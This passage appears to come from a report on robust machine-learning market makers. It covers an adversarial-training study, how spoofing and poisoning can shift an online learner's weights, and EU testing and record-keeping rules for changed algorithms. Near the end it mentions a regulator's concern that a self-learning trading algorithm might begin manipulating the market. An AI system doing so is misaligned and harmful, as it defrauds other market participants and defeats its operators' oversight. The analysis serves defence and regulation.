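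Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, published an extended version in September 2026. In their market, trades come in clusters and move the price. They also gave the market maker an LSTM network. They tested it in 19 simulated markets alongside three alternatives, which had trained in one fixed market, in randomly chosen markets, or with the older method. The table shows the average result in the worst 10 per cent of cases for three of the test markets:

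| Test market | Trained in one market | Trained in random markets | Older adversarial method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Falling price | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Rising price, few orders, clustering and price impact | -4.9 | -1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

The older method beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets, while the new one did so in 18. Yang and Xu attribute much of the improvement to the LSTM. They did not report results for an LSTM market maker trained in random markets, so it isn't clear how much the adversary contributed.

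The program trained in a single market did worst everywhere, even in that market. Varied training can't fully explain this, because a program should have an advantage in the market it trained in. Some of the differences may come from how well each program had learned within the fixed training budget.

A more basic limitation of the method as a defence against manipulation is that its adversary sets market conditions and posts no deceptive orders. The market maker's only inputs are its recent inventory and the time, so a spoofer can't mislead it through the order book, but the market maker can't use any information in the book either. A manipulator could still affect it by trading with it. It may also be vulnerable to unfamiliar opponents, since defenders in the Go experiments that beat every opponent from their training still lost to new ones. Yang and Xu warn that a program that is hard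 to exploit in its training game may still do badly in unfamiliar markets.

### What EU rules require when an algorithm changes

Trading firms in the EU must test an algorithm before they use it and after every "material change". These duties come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets, and from a detailed standard called RTS 6. In its non-binding February 2026 briefing, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Firms must approve each material change and record its time.

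This is straightforward for a frozen model but less clear for one that is periodically retrained. ESMA lists "retraining or modifying machine learning components" among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider new tests, which is weaker than requiring a test after every refit. Its warning that small changes can add up also applies to retraining.

An online learner that updates every second changes its weights about 30,600 times a trading day, so no firm could approve each change. The briefing doesn't explain how the rules apply to such a model. A firm could reasonably test the updating method together with a range of permitted weights, such as 1.5 to 2.5 in the toy model, and stop the program for new tests if a weight left that range. This would also limit the effect of poisoning. With w at 2.5, a spoof that raises the imbalance to 0.8 shifts the forecast by 2 ticks,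 compared with 1.6 before the attack and almost 4 after fifty pushes without a limit.

The required tests are meant to stop an algorithm from contributing to disorderly markets or facilitating abuse, but they don't directly measure whether others can manipulate it. The stress tests, for example, check whether a firm's systems can process twice the highest volume of the past six months. A firm could pass them even if every spoof could manipulate its model. Firms must also review their algorithms every year, and ESMA wants national supervisors to examine how firms take AI into account in this review. The review would be a natural place to include simulated spoofs and poisoning, but the briefing mentions neither.

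The rules make each change to a model more expensive to approve, which probably encourages firms to update their models less often. Less frequent updates reduce the risk of poisoning, but they also give spoofers more time to exploit a weakness once they find it. An exception for urgent corrections would help, provided that the firm tested the corrected model soon after deploying it.

In its April 2026 report, the AFM proposed minimum standards for documenting model versions, retraining history, changes to a model's objective and human interventions. Its main concern is that a self-learning algorithm may begin to manipulate the market, or that later training may weaken safeguards against manipulation.

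The same records would help a firm whose model was manipulated. If it stored the weights and the observations behind each update, it could see when a weight began to drift, restore an earlier version and rerun the learning without the suspicious data. A model of moderate size would need little storage for this. A thousand weights saved every second, at eight bytes each, take up about 245 megabytes per trading day.
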